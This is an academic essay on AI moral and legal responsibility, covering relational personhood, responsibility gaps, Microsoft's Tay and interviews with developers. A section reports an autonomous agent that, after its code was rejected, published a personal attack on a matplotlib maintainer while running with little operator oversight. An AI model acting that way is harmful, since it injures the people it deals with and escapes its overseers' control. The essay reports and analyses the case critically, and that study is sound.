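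*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) retells an example of Gunkel's. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and battlefield promotions to their units' robots, called Packbots. Some soldiers risked their lives to protect the robots, although they knew the robots could not suffer. Gunkel suggests that they were protecting the social world they had built around the robot. Kant similarly thought that people should treat animals well because of what they owe to themselves and other people. But if Gunkel is right about the soldiers' reason, their duty was to the unit, and the Packbot had no claim of its own.

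Designers can also produce the relationship on purpose. Pasandi and Pasandi support their relational approach with a 2024 experiment in which Ladak and colleagues asked 1,163 people about different imaginary AIs. A physical body, helpful behaviour, autonomous decisions and emotional expression all made people more inclined to give an AI moral consideration. The experiment shows how people extend moral concern, but not whether they are right to. A company can also add every one of these features to a product. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly argues that empathy for robots with eyes, voices or names "reveals projection" and does not create sentience.

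Relationships alone cannot determine which people or machines have legitimate claims. It is hard to know whether a machine suffers, which is a reason to be careful about building one that might. But this difficulty does not make suffering irrelevant to what people would owe such a machine.

### People before robots

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk reject the debate over robot rights. Like Verbeek, they think that technologies mediate human life, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that a robot is part of how people live rather than another being that lives alongside them, so it is not something that can be granted or denied rights. They think the debate distracts from biased systems, exploited labour and lost privacy, which mostly harm the least privileged, and from the failure of those who design, sell and deploy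 machines to take responsibility.

The charge of distraction is hard to prove, since people can worry about more than one thing at once. The claim about what robots are is convincing for the loan software but may not hold for all future machines. *Artificial Persons* (2026) bases personhood on the two moral powers John Rawls described, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. The paper doubts that current AI systems have these powers but considers it likely that future ones will. It also quotes a 2026 declaration by political and civil organisations that developers should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". This is close to Bryson's advice and makes sense only if such systems are possible.

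Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, is also suspicious of describing robots as agents or patients. He treats AI as an assemblage, a network that includes people's habits, data and labour as well as machines and business interests. The bank's software depends on the repayment records of thousands of borrowers who never agreed to help design it. Hanson makes the network responsible, but Mühlhoff wants the people in it to take responsibility, including for effects they did not foresee and systems they do not own, because inventions develop uses beyond their original purpose.

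Mühlhoff says people should adopt the assemblage view because it helps them see power, and that it is not a theory of what AI really is. If someone believes a chatbot is an autonomous agent, Mühlhoff would rather ask where the belief came from and who profits from it than tell the person it is mistaken. But he also says that anthropomorphism is metaphysically wrong. He needs this claim more than he admits, because showing that a belief benefits a company does not show that it is false.

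Mühlhoff's account of responsibility also has a practical difficulty. He gives tasks to users, voters, regulators and ethicists, which could leave the refused applicant responsible for the data habits that helped train the software. He wants to avoid blaming victims, and he directs his strongest demands at companies and the governments that should regulate them. Young's distinctions between degrees of power and privilege would help explain why he asks more of them.

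### Instruments in relation

*Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics* (Coeckelbergh, 2021) criticises two ways of thinking about robots that people respond to as if they were human. One, which Coeckelbergh calls naive instrumentalism, holds that a robot is really just a machine and that anyone who sees it as a person is under an illusion. Among its supporters, some designers use the illusion because it makes patients more willing to cooperate with a care robot, while Bryson would tell designers to avoid it. Coeckelbergh thinks both groups treat the robot as something outside human life, which people pick up for a purpose and put down again.

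The other way of thinking is uncritical posthumanism, which welcomes robots into society as quasi-persons or "others". Coeckelbergh says that Donna Haraway and Bruno Latour can be read this way, and that Gunkel's own view is more critical. Coeckelbergh objects that people make robots, use them and give them meaning, so a robot can never be wholly other. Someone charmed by a robot's otherness may also fail to ask who is collecting data through it.

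Coeckelbergh says that his own view is "not a middle position" between these two views. He rejects an assumption that he thinks they share, that people and robots are separate things that later come into contact. He calls robots "instruments-in-relation". For example, a hospital might introduce a robot to talk to patients. The robot is a means to communication, but it also changes what communication means in the hospital, where only people used to talk with patients. Likewise, a household robot with a woman's name can reinforce the idea that women should do the housework, even if it cleans perfectly.

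Coeckelbergh concludes that roboticists are responsible for the meanings their robots create as well as for whether the robots work. They cannot control every meaning, since a user may find a friendly gesture hostile. He expects them to at least try to imagine such effects, with help from the humanities and social sciences, and to respond to the people affected. He also gives users some responsibility, as citizens. He offers developers no rule, but his argument raises questions they could ask before giving a machine a name. He leaves moral status aside in this paper and does not say whether anyone should build humanlike robots.

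### Standing by degrees

Pasandi and Pasandi want to turn relational ideas into rules. Their framework, RELATE, sorts interactions with AI into four tiers, and the obligations increase as the relationship deepens.

| Tier | Kind of system | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A calculator or search engine | The ordinary duties of designers to users |
| 1 | A system that adapts to its user, such as a recommendation algorithm | Transparency about how it adapts |
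| 2 | A chatbot that remembers its user and mirrors emotions | Designers answer for the effects of these features on the relationship |
| 3 | A companion that encourages daily contact and attachment | "Graduated moral consideration" |

Pasandi and Pasandi place Replika, an app that offers an AI companion, in the highest tier. They cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that the company's changes to its chatbots' personalities had damaged users' mental health. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3 per cent said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A company that can help or hurt people this much has duties to them, and Pasandi and Pasandi argue that product safety rules do not cover all of these duties.

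But it is not clear that the companion itself gains anything. In the middle tiers, designers owe duties to users. Even in the highest tier, Pasandi and Pasandi base moral consideration on the unequal power between a system designed to create attachment and the person who feels it. That is a reason to protect the person, and a rule against changing a companion's personality without warning would do so without anyone having to decide whether the companion has any moral standing.

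### Pragmatic personhood

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for practical reasons. They think it is a mistake to look for the property that makes something a person. A society can confer these rights and responsibilities separately, so it could make an AI liable to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

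Leibo and colleagues have two precedents. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. And in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. The law holds the ship responsible for damage, while in the river's case it mainly gives people duties towards the river. Leibo and colleagues imagine AIs of both kinds. An AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers might keep running after its owner dies and then cause harm, leaving no owner to sue, as can happen with a ship. A family might come to regard an AI trained on a grandmother's diaries and messages as something like an ancestor, and feel obliged to protect it.

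To make an AI answerable, they suggest registering it, requiring it to hold money or insurance, and cutting off its access to computing power if it misbehaves. In one version, loosely inspired by Confucian role ethics, an AI could operate only within a network of supervisors and peers, who would bear some of the consequences of its misconduct. They reject simply requiring every AI to have a human or corporate sponsor, because an owner may die or go into hiding.

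The ownerless AI is the best case for their proposal, but dealing with one may not require personhood. An AI that pays for its own servers has to rent them from a company, and the law could forbid that company to serve an AI without a living sponsor. A court can also order the removal of a dangerous product without treating it as a defendant. Personhood would give victims a fund to claim from, though compulsory insurance for whoever deploys the system could also provide one.

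### A shield for developers

Many lawyers worry that artificial persons would protect the people behind them. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the main danger as a "convenient liability shield" that lets developers and deployers deflect blame. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that victims might win cases against AI defendants that have no assets. It says compulsory insurance or human oversight could close this loophole, but would require substantial changes to the law. *From Slaves to Synths?* suggests using ordinary corporate structures if a need arises, with open limits on liability and the rules that already bind companies.

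A precedent from Roman law that Leibo and colleagues use shows how the shield would work. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the peculium, for a slave to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the fund's value. If the bank did the same for its loan software, the refused applicants could share only what the fund contained, the bank would keep the rest of its profits, and the head of lending would not have to explain anything. Leibo and colleagues also assume that the companies providing the underlying models are already properly accountable, which is the main point a critic of those companies would dispute.

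A legislature could grant AI personhood without this effect by making the AI liable in addition to its developer and deployer. Applicants could then sue the AI as well, and they could still question as many people as before. But a company that lobbied for AI personhood would have little reason to ask for this version.

### Which instrumentalist claims survive

The arguments in this debate often appear together as attacks on instrumentalism, but they have different targets.

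| Argument | The system is neutral | It bears no responsibility | People owe it nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics of artefacts and the three kinds of bias | Rejects | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Extended agency | Rejects | Rejects, since people and machines share it | Leaves open |
| Relational turn on moral standing | Not its main target | Leaves open | Challenges |
| Birhane and van Dijk, and the assemblage view | Reject | Accept | Accept |
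| Instruments-in-relation | Rejects | Accepts | Leaves open |
| Pragmatic personhood | Not its main target | Rejects where a penalty would be useful | Rejects where a right would be useful |

The case against AI being neutral is much stronger than the case against it being a tool. It rests on evidence of biased systems and measurable effects on users, and even the best defence of neutrality leaves designers with some responsibility. Those who argue that machines should be held responsible, or that we owe them something, have not shown that today's systems have the abilities needed to answer for their actions or have interests of their own.

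None of these arguments refutes instrumentalism about responsibility. Leibo and colleagues come close to applying it to machines, because they would penalise an AI to deter, correct or remove it. Carla, the colleague at the bank who would call the software responsible if penalties could change its behaviour, would probably support their proposal. Ben, who thinks the software favours some neighbourhoods by design but will never answer for anything, would be closer to Birhane and van Dijk. He would also blame the developers more, since on his view they cannot share the blame with what they built.

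## Whether anyone is left to answer when systems learn and many people build them

Ben would blame the developers for the refused loans because he thinks a machine can never share the blame. But it might be unfair to blame the developers too. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this happens with a growing class of machines:

1. People can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
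2. Some machines change their behaviour as they learn, so nobody has enough control over what they do.
3. The machines themselves cannot be responsible.
4. So when one of them causes harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons could be independent enough to excuse their developers and commanders, but not enough to be blamed themselves. A complete record of how the machine worked would not solve the problem. Oimann and Tollon point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the difficulty is not just that people don't know what caused what.

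### Microsoft's explanations for Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer. Fortune (2016) printed the company's first explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Microsoft said it was making adjustments, but did not mention any mistake by its staff. In another statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, the company blamed a "coordinated effort by some users".

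Microsoft apologised on 25 March. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes the filters, user studies and stress tests that came before the release. The company admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". It added that it could not fully predict how people would misuse such systems without learning from mistakes.

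The first explanation relies on Matthias's second premise, since it presents the tweets as something that happened while Tay was learning. The apology only partly rejects his conclusion. Microsoft took responsibility for failing to foresee the attack, but not for deciding to let strangers on Twitter influence what Tay said, a decision entirely under its control.

Matthias could reply that controlling the release is not the same as controlling each tweet. But people are often responsible for things they did not control in detail. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible for the bite, although they did not choose which child it bit. Matthias has a better case if the developers were careful. If Microsoft had prevented this attack and users had then found another that no competent engineer would have thought of, it would be hard to say who deserved blame for the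 resulting tweets.

Microsoft's remark about learning from mistakes makes this excuse less convincing, because it shows that the company expected some. The developer also learns from mistakes that other people suffer from.

### Whether the gap is old and harmless

Oimann and Tollon describe three kinds of reply to Matthias. Some philosophers argue that somebody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, as Johnson does when she says that releasing an unpredictable program is itself risky. Others change the conditions so that a person can have duties without being in control, as Goetze does with moral entanglement. The rest accept that nobody is responsible and regard the harm as an accident.

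Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that the responsibility gap exists, but that older technologies had it too and that it is not a problem. For example, a bridge might collapse because of a weakness in the steel that no engineer of the time could have detected. People would mourn the victims without concluding that nobody should build bridges.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that AI need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The chapter points out that the gap concerns only moral responsibility, meaning whether it is fitting to praise, blame or punish someone. Developers still have the duties of their role, and the less they can predict what a system will do, the more carefully they must think about it beforehand.

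The gap may be harmless if only blame is missing, because victims have no legitimate target for punishment when nobody is at fault. But victims usually want more than someone to blame, and on Goetze's and Kiener's accounts, someone can owe them an answer without being at fault. So whether the gap is harmless depends on whether anyone has a duty to answer and carries it out.

The comparison with older technology also leaves out how often harm occurs. Undetectable weaknesses in bridges are rare, but a company that runs a learning system on millions of people can expect to cause harm regularly, even if it can't foresee each case. It also earns money from the use that causes the harm. If everyone treated each case as an accident, the company could plan for these harms without being held responsible for them.

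### Two pictures of responsibility

Oimann and Tollon think the dispute about AI repeats an older one. Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about a person, such as whether he could have acted otherwise, settled whether he was responsible, and that other people's resentment was at best evidence of those facts. On Oimann and Tollon's reading, Strawson argued the reverse, that the practice of holding people responsible settles who is responsible.

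They examined seven authors and found that those who believe in a responsibility gap rely on the older picture. They found nobody who combined belief in the gap with Strawson's picture. They don't decide whether the gap exists, but they conclude that the problem lies in "how we think about responsibility" and not in the technology.

Strawson's view does make some cases easier. Microsoft plausibly showed too little regard for the people Tay might insult, and one can blame it for that without settling who controlled Tay's tweets. But if the practice of blaming were enough to settle who is responsible, people could make young children responsible just by starting to blame them. Defenders of this view therefore say that resentment must also be fitting. Whether it is fitting to resent a developer surely depends partly on what the developer knew and could have done, so knowledge and control matter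 again. If everyone involved took enough care, there is no lack of regard to resent, and the gap remains.

Oimann and Tollon also mention evidence that people tend to attribute moral responsibility to machines. This complicates using Strawson's picture to show that a human must be responsible. Unless those attributions are unfitting, that picture would imply that the machines are responsible.

### A gap in vulnerability

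Vallor and Vierkant agree that there is a gap, but they identify it as a difference in vulnerability between people and systems such as AI. They don't see it as a lack of control, since human beings often lack control as well.

When one person wrongs another, both usually have something to lose. The wrongdoer may feel ashamed or lose a friend, which gives the victim's complaint some force. When loan software refuses an applicant, he may lose the chance of a home, but nothing he says can hurt the software. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as a reason why today's machines cannot be responsible, since there is no point in blaming something that people's reactions cannot affect. The chapter adds that being able to suffer is not enough, because dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

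Identifying the people behind the software does not by itself close this gap in vulnerability. The head of lending can feel shame, but she may never learn that the applicant exists. Closing the gap would require those who run the system to face the people it affects and to have something at stake when they do. Large bureaucracies had the same gap before AI, but software lets a bank refuse many more people without anyone meeting them. Making just anyone at the bank suffer for the refusals would not help, because the applicant needs an answer from someone who can change the decision.

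### Four barriers to accountability

Relational accounts bring more people into the discussion, including users, data workers, regulators and whole neighbourhoods. A critic who objects that they spread responsibility until nobody has any would be confusing the problem of many hands with a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* explains the difference using the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights for the captain. This was a problem of many hands, because many people were responsible but it was difficult to know how much each was responsible for. In a responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible.

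Involving many people can hide responsibility, but does not by itself remove it. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: many hands contribute to a system, people use computers as scapegoats, programmers dismiss errors as inevitable "bugs", and software companies own their products but use licence terms to refuse liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning has made these barriers harder to overcome.

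More people now take part in building an AI system than before. One team may define the problem, another train the model and a third monitor it, often starting from a model that another company trained for general use. Bias can enter at any of these stages and grow at later ones, but Cooper and colleagues consider tracing that bias a technical challenge that people can meet.

Errors are also easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can say that any wrong diagnosis is an expected error. If accuracy later falls well below 94 per cent, they can call that a bug. Either way, a patient with an undetected cancer gets no answer. The phrase "accountable algorithms" makes matters worse by suggesting that the algorithm itself should answer. Nissenbaum had compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet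 in a shooting.

Cooper and colleagues would keep relational accounts, and they combine Bovens's theory with Nissenbaum's, which is about blame. People whose faulty actions cause harm normally belong among those who must answer, and the people they harm belong in the forum that questions them. But Cooper and colleagues warn that involving affected people in the design of a system increases the number of people who contribute to it, and that a company could later blame the participants for the result.

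The bank could do this to residents who had advised it on the loan software. The residents could reply that the bank consulted them because it owed them an answer, and that advising it did not transfer that duty to them. A relational account spreads responsibility too thinly only if it confuses the people who owe an answer with the people who are owed one, and Coeckelbergh distinguishes the two. Young's model is more open to the objection because it gives victims some of the work of reform, though none of the blame.

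In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) draw on 15 publications and interviews with 27 AI professionals to list 20 conditions that they say can make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They think "barriers" is too hopeful a word for these conditions. Some concern the machine, which nobody can imprison or rehabilitate. Others concern the people around it, such as competitive pressure to release products quickly. But Nguyen and colleagues also say that accountability may become possible if people change the arrangement itself, so their claim is that no amount of effort will help while the arrangement stays the same. This is still a useful warning to companies that respond to failures only by adding training courses.

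### Moral crumple zones

One of the conditions in *No One to Blame* is "nominal responsibility", in which someone is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene. After an accident, such a person can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company that made it. Someone is still held responsible, but too much of the responsibility falls on the person nearest the accident.

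Some doctors expect this to happen to them. For *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 19 US physicians looked at a mock-up of an AI tool that recommended drugs and doses. It resembled ordinary patient-record software, and they imagined using it to treat a hospital patient. They wanted to use the tool to care for their patients, colleagues, hospital and profession, but uncertainty about their legal liability would have kept them from acting on its recommendations and led them to avoid it.

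The interviews show that doctors may give up a useful tool because they fear having to answer for it alone. The physicians were responding to an imaginary case, so their answers cannot establish how often doctors take the blame for software errors or what a court would decide. American law already requires doctors to meet professional standards of skill and care, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice.

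The remark in the title is also partly right. A relational theorist should want the doctor to explain the prescription, since she wrote it and the patient came to her for treatment, even though she may not be the right person to blame. But she can explain only what she has been able to find out. If the tool recommended a dangerous dose because of an error in its training data, its developers owe her an account of that error so that she can give the patient an honest answer.

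### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical version of the responsibility gap. They model groups of people and AI programs whose actions affect one another, and set four requirements for dividing responsibility among the members:

- **Attributability:** a member can have a share only if its action affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given the outcome when it acted.
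- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when at least one person and one program form a feedback loop, as when a doctor corrects a program that then adapts to the corrections. It assumes that each program's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and what the program computes independently. It also assumes that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that its members can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it.

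Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a program's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any program in the loop. They argue that no member can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). This total is less than 1 whenever

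*a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

In a loop of three, the limit on *a* is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member's share is at most 0.3, so the three shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

None of the paper's three main examples exceeds the limit. A hospital scores 0.175 and a trading firm 0.621, both below the limit of 0.67, and a government office has no feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga get a positive result by raising the trading firm's autonomy to 0.7. They also tested 3,000 computer-generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

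The foreseeability requirement is the main weakness. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. Under the requirement, his share of the responsibility cannot exceed a sixth, because he could have given this outcome a probability of only one in six. Nobody else did anything, so the other five-sixths belongs to nobody. This is absurd, because people can be fully responsible for an unlikely result if they had no right to take the risk. The four requirements can therefore conflict even when there is an obvious culprit and no AI or feedback loop is involved.

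Completeness is doubtful too, because responsibility need not come in shares of a fixed total. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention joint and several liability, a legal rule under which each of several defendants can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. Their method of dividing responsibility can also give shares to programs. The hospital's loop contains one doctor and two programs, and the method would give a share to all three, even though a patient could not get an explanation from either program.

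Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, a view they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. This helps relational accounts less than it seems to, because a patient still would not know whom to ask. The theorem is more useful as design advice. Developers can avoid some unpredictable results by not letting a program adapt to its reviewers during the review.

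### Two faults and one refusal

Adding up causes has a more basic problem. Suppose the bank buys credit records from a data company that leaves out rent payments, so reliable tenants seem riskier than they are. The head of lending has also set a strict threshold for approving loans. A refusal is wrongful if the applicant would have repaid the loan.

| Gap in the data | Strict threshold | Wrongful refusals among applicants who would have repaid |
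|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2% |
| Yes | No | 3% |
| No | Yes | 3% |
| Yes | Yes | 6% |

Together the two faults added four percentage points to the refusal rate. The data company says that its gap alone would have added only one point, and the bank says the same about its threshold. If both are right about their shares, nobody is responsible for the other two points. The applicants' lawyer replies that correcting either fault would have reduced refusals from 6 to 3 per cent. By this count each party is responsible for three points, a total of six, although the faults added only four.

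All these calculations are correct. The combined effect of the two faults differs from the sum of their separate effects because each fault makes the other worse. Tibebu and Shemtaga associate this kind of problem with feedback loops, but there is no loop here.

A formula could still divide the four points. One method, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages what each fault adds when it comes first and when it comes second. That gives each party two points, the average of one and three. But the split would be the same if the data company had concealed the gap for years and the head of lending had relied on its assurances when she set her threshold. The company would then be much more to blame, although it had caused no more of the refusals.

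The formula also doesn't determine who owes the applicant an answer. Out of 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, the software refuses 60. Assuming neither fault ever helped anyone get a loan, it would have refused 20 of those 60 even without the faults. Even if the applicant is one of those 20, the bank owes him its reasons, because he applied to the bank and it refused him. The data company owes the bank an account of what its records leave out, because the bank cannot give honest reasons without it.

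The percentages are more helpful for deciding what to repair. Correcting either fault first saves three points, and correcting the other then saves only one more. The bank could lower its threshold tomorrow while the data company spends a year collecting rent records, but the faster repair would not mean the bank had been more at fault.

### An AI agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected some code from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system for autonomous agents. Willison (2026) reports that the code was meant to improve performance slightly and had clearly come from an AI. Matplotlib required human contributors, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of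 the AI Revolution*. The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously six days later, and Shambaugh published the operator's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator had usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and, in coarser language, not to be unpleasant. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know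 when some of the more aggressive lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without instructions to attack him, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. The agent's activity record supports the first possibility, because the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. The Shamblog presents this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself.

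If so, the operator did not control what the post said, as Matthias's argument requires. But the operator, like Aristotle's drunken offender, had chosen to give up that control by telling the agent not to ask, and then left it running for six days after the attack. If the agent had written the aggressive lines itself, the operator would be less at fault, but would still have failed to check a file that anyone running the agent could read. Even an operator who had checked carefully would be morally entangled with what the agent did, and would owe Shambaugh at least an apology.

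For those six days, somebody was responsible for the agent, but Shambaugh did not know who its operator was. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the similar example of stepping in chewing gum on a city street. Whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand but is long gone.

Several of Nissenbaum's barriers made the operator harder to find or hold to account. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability. They detected 17 of their 20 conditions in the case. The agent's account also posted a comment in favour of using the machine as a scapegoat. According to the comment, an operator is less responsible than an employer because an operator can do little to correct an agent except add a note to its instructions, but the operator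 could also have switched the agent off.

Public reactions were a poor guide to who was responsible. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. Nguyen and colleagues note that these came mainly from discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog, rather than to Shambaugh's account or the original exchange about the code. People who had read only the agent's version resented Shambaugh, the maintainer, so Strawson's view of responsibility must also require that resentment be fitting.

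Applied here, the impossibility theorem implies, strangely, that giving the agent more freedom would leave the operator with less to answer for. The operator and the agent form a loop of two, for which the limit on autonomy is 0.5. If the agent's autonomy was 0.8, an invented figure, each could have at most 20 per cent of the responsibility, and the other 60 per cent would belong to nobody.

Vallor and Vierkant's idea fits the case better. Shambaugh used his real name and had a reputation to lose. He described the agent as "ephemeral, editable" and easy to copy without limit, so nothing he wrote could hurt it, and its anonymous operator was almost as safe.

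The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. AI had produced false or damaging text about Shambaugh in both the attack and the article, but with the article, readers knew whom to complain to, and the site and the reporter had reputations to protect.

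The operator also apologised, according to The Decoder, though Shambaugh thought the apology half-hearted. If Kiener is right that taking responsibility gives the victim a claim, an anonymous apology gives a very weak one. Shambaugh can go back to Ars Technica with more questions, but the operator can stop answering at any time.

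## How developers understand their own responsibility

One person operated the agent that attacked Shambaugh, and had told it not to ask. Professional developers more often build one part of a system and hand it to someone else, who adapts it and hands it on again. When the finished system harms a stranger, each of them may sincerely think that preventing the harm was someone else's job. Interviews suggest that some developers think this way because they regard AI as a neutral tool, as critics of the instrumental theory often suppose. Many others recognise the harm but don't think it is their job to prevent it, or don't have the power to.

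### Located accountability

Much of the research on developers draws on the idea of located accountability, which Suchman (2002) set out in *Located accountabilities in technology production* after twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. She contrasts located accountability with a "view from nowhere", in which designers treat a technology as a self-contained device and ignore their own involvement in it. She wants designers to see building a system as "entry into the networks of working relations" through which people make a technology and put it to use.

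Suchman builds on Donna Haraway's argument that everyone knows the world from a particular position, so all knowledge is partial. She concludes that people are responsible for their own partial view, and that developers therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody can foresee everything.

At the bank, located accountability would require the developers to know who compiled the repayment records and who would act on the scores, to tell those people what had not been tested, and to listen to their replies. It would not require the developers to foresee every effect of the loan software. A developer could complete an ethics checklist without speaking to any of these people.

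### Somebody else's job

Suchman wrote long before companies routinely assembled AI systems from ready-made parts. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, used her idea to study people who work that way. They interviewed 27 people in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. All but one were men. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and Widder and Nafus looked for recurring themes in the transcripts. This method is good for exploring how people think, but not for measuring how common their views are.

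Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules so that someone can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. Widder and Nafus argue that this habit also teaches developers to treat everything outside their module, including the people the software affects, as someone else's concern. Their participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that someone earlier or later in what they saw as a supply chain should deal with it. Widder and Nafus call this dislocated accountability.

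One participant, who worked on general-purpose tools, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment. If a customer bought the equipment and turned the pipe into gun barrels, the participant did not know how he could stop it, "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who had built a machine-translation demonstration thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. The technical lead on a virtual-reality product for the defence industry, who worked closer to the users, was relieved that programme managers dealt with customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

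Only the toolmaker clearly relied on the neutrality thesis, and Widder and Nafus heard such arguments most often from people at the start of the chain. The translation engineer knew that translations could be biased, but expected the next engineer to deal with it. Winner's argument about bridges might change the toolmaker's mind, but it would make no difference to the translation engineer. He did not seem to be making excuses, since he had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be much use to people studying ethics.

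Participants found it harder to pass responsibility on to others outside work. When one of them told people he worked in AI, they asked whether he was getting people killed with drones. He wondered how far he was involved, but felt he could not deny his involvement. A relational theorist would expect this, because somebody was now asking him for an answer.

Another participant watched videos that a potential client had supplied as training data, showing garment workers who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The client wanted software to track what the workers were doing and called this "object tracking", but she realised that the system would count a worker's rest as doing nothing. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. The team was able to avoid the work but apparently didn't have enough power to refuse it openly, and the client could still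 take the project to another company.

Older studies had already found that concern did not lead reliably to action. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies. All six thought it useful for their organisation to consider ethics, but said that their development practices did not do so. The word "ethics" may have been part of the problem. One interviewee avoided it because everyone understood it differently, yet all six worried about issues such as transparency. All five companies were concerned about whether their own developers could understand the systems, but only three had clearly acted on this concern. With so few respondents, these findings can only suggest what larger studies should look for.

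Research inside one large AI company in 2020 and 2021, which also produced *Tech workers’ perspectives on ethical issues in AI development*, identified time as a further problem. The researchers interviewed AI practitioners and other tech workers, and used feminist political thought to interpret the interviews. Products and business relationships kept changing, so it was hard to settle who would be responsible for a system later. Engineers had little incentive to do the dull maintenance that keeps a system working, and personal and organisational obstacles made it hard for them to take ownership of its effects. The researchers concluded that responsibility depends on a work culture that lets people respond to problems and answer for their products over many years. Other companies may have different cultures, so this single case cannot show how common these difficulties were.

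All these interviews took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The interviewees described an industry in which fewer products depended on a handful of very large models, so their account of who supplied what to whom is now partly out of date.

### What developers believe and what they can do

Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) report in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* on interviews with 40 developers around the world, 19 women and 21 men, between February and October 2022. Griffin found most of them through LinkedIn and conducted all the interviews. To protect participants from their employers, the researchers guaranteed anonymity and agreed with them not to discuss particular projects.

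Several participants told Griffin, without being asked about neutrality, that algorithms were just tools and that the data or the users made them fair or unfair. Seventeen described their occupation as neither ethical nor unethical, mostly because it was too new for anyone to have examined it. But when participants talked about their own models, they often mentioned the motives and incentives behind the design, which suggests that their belief in neutrality was less firm than it sounded.

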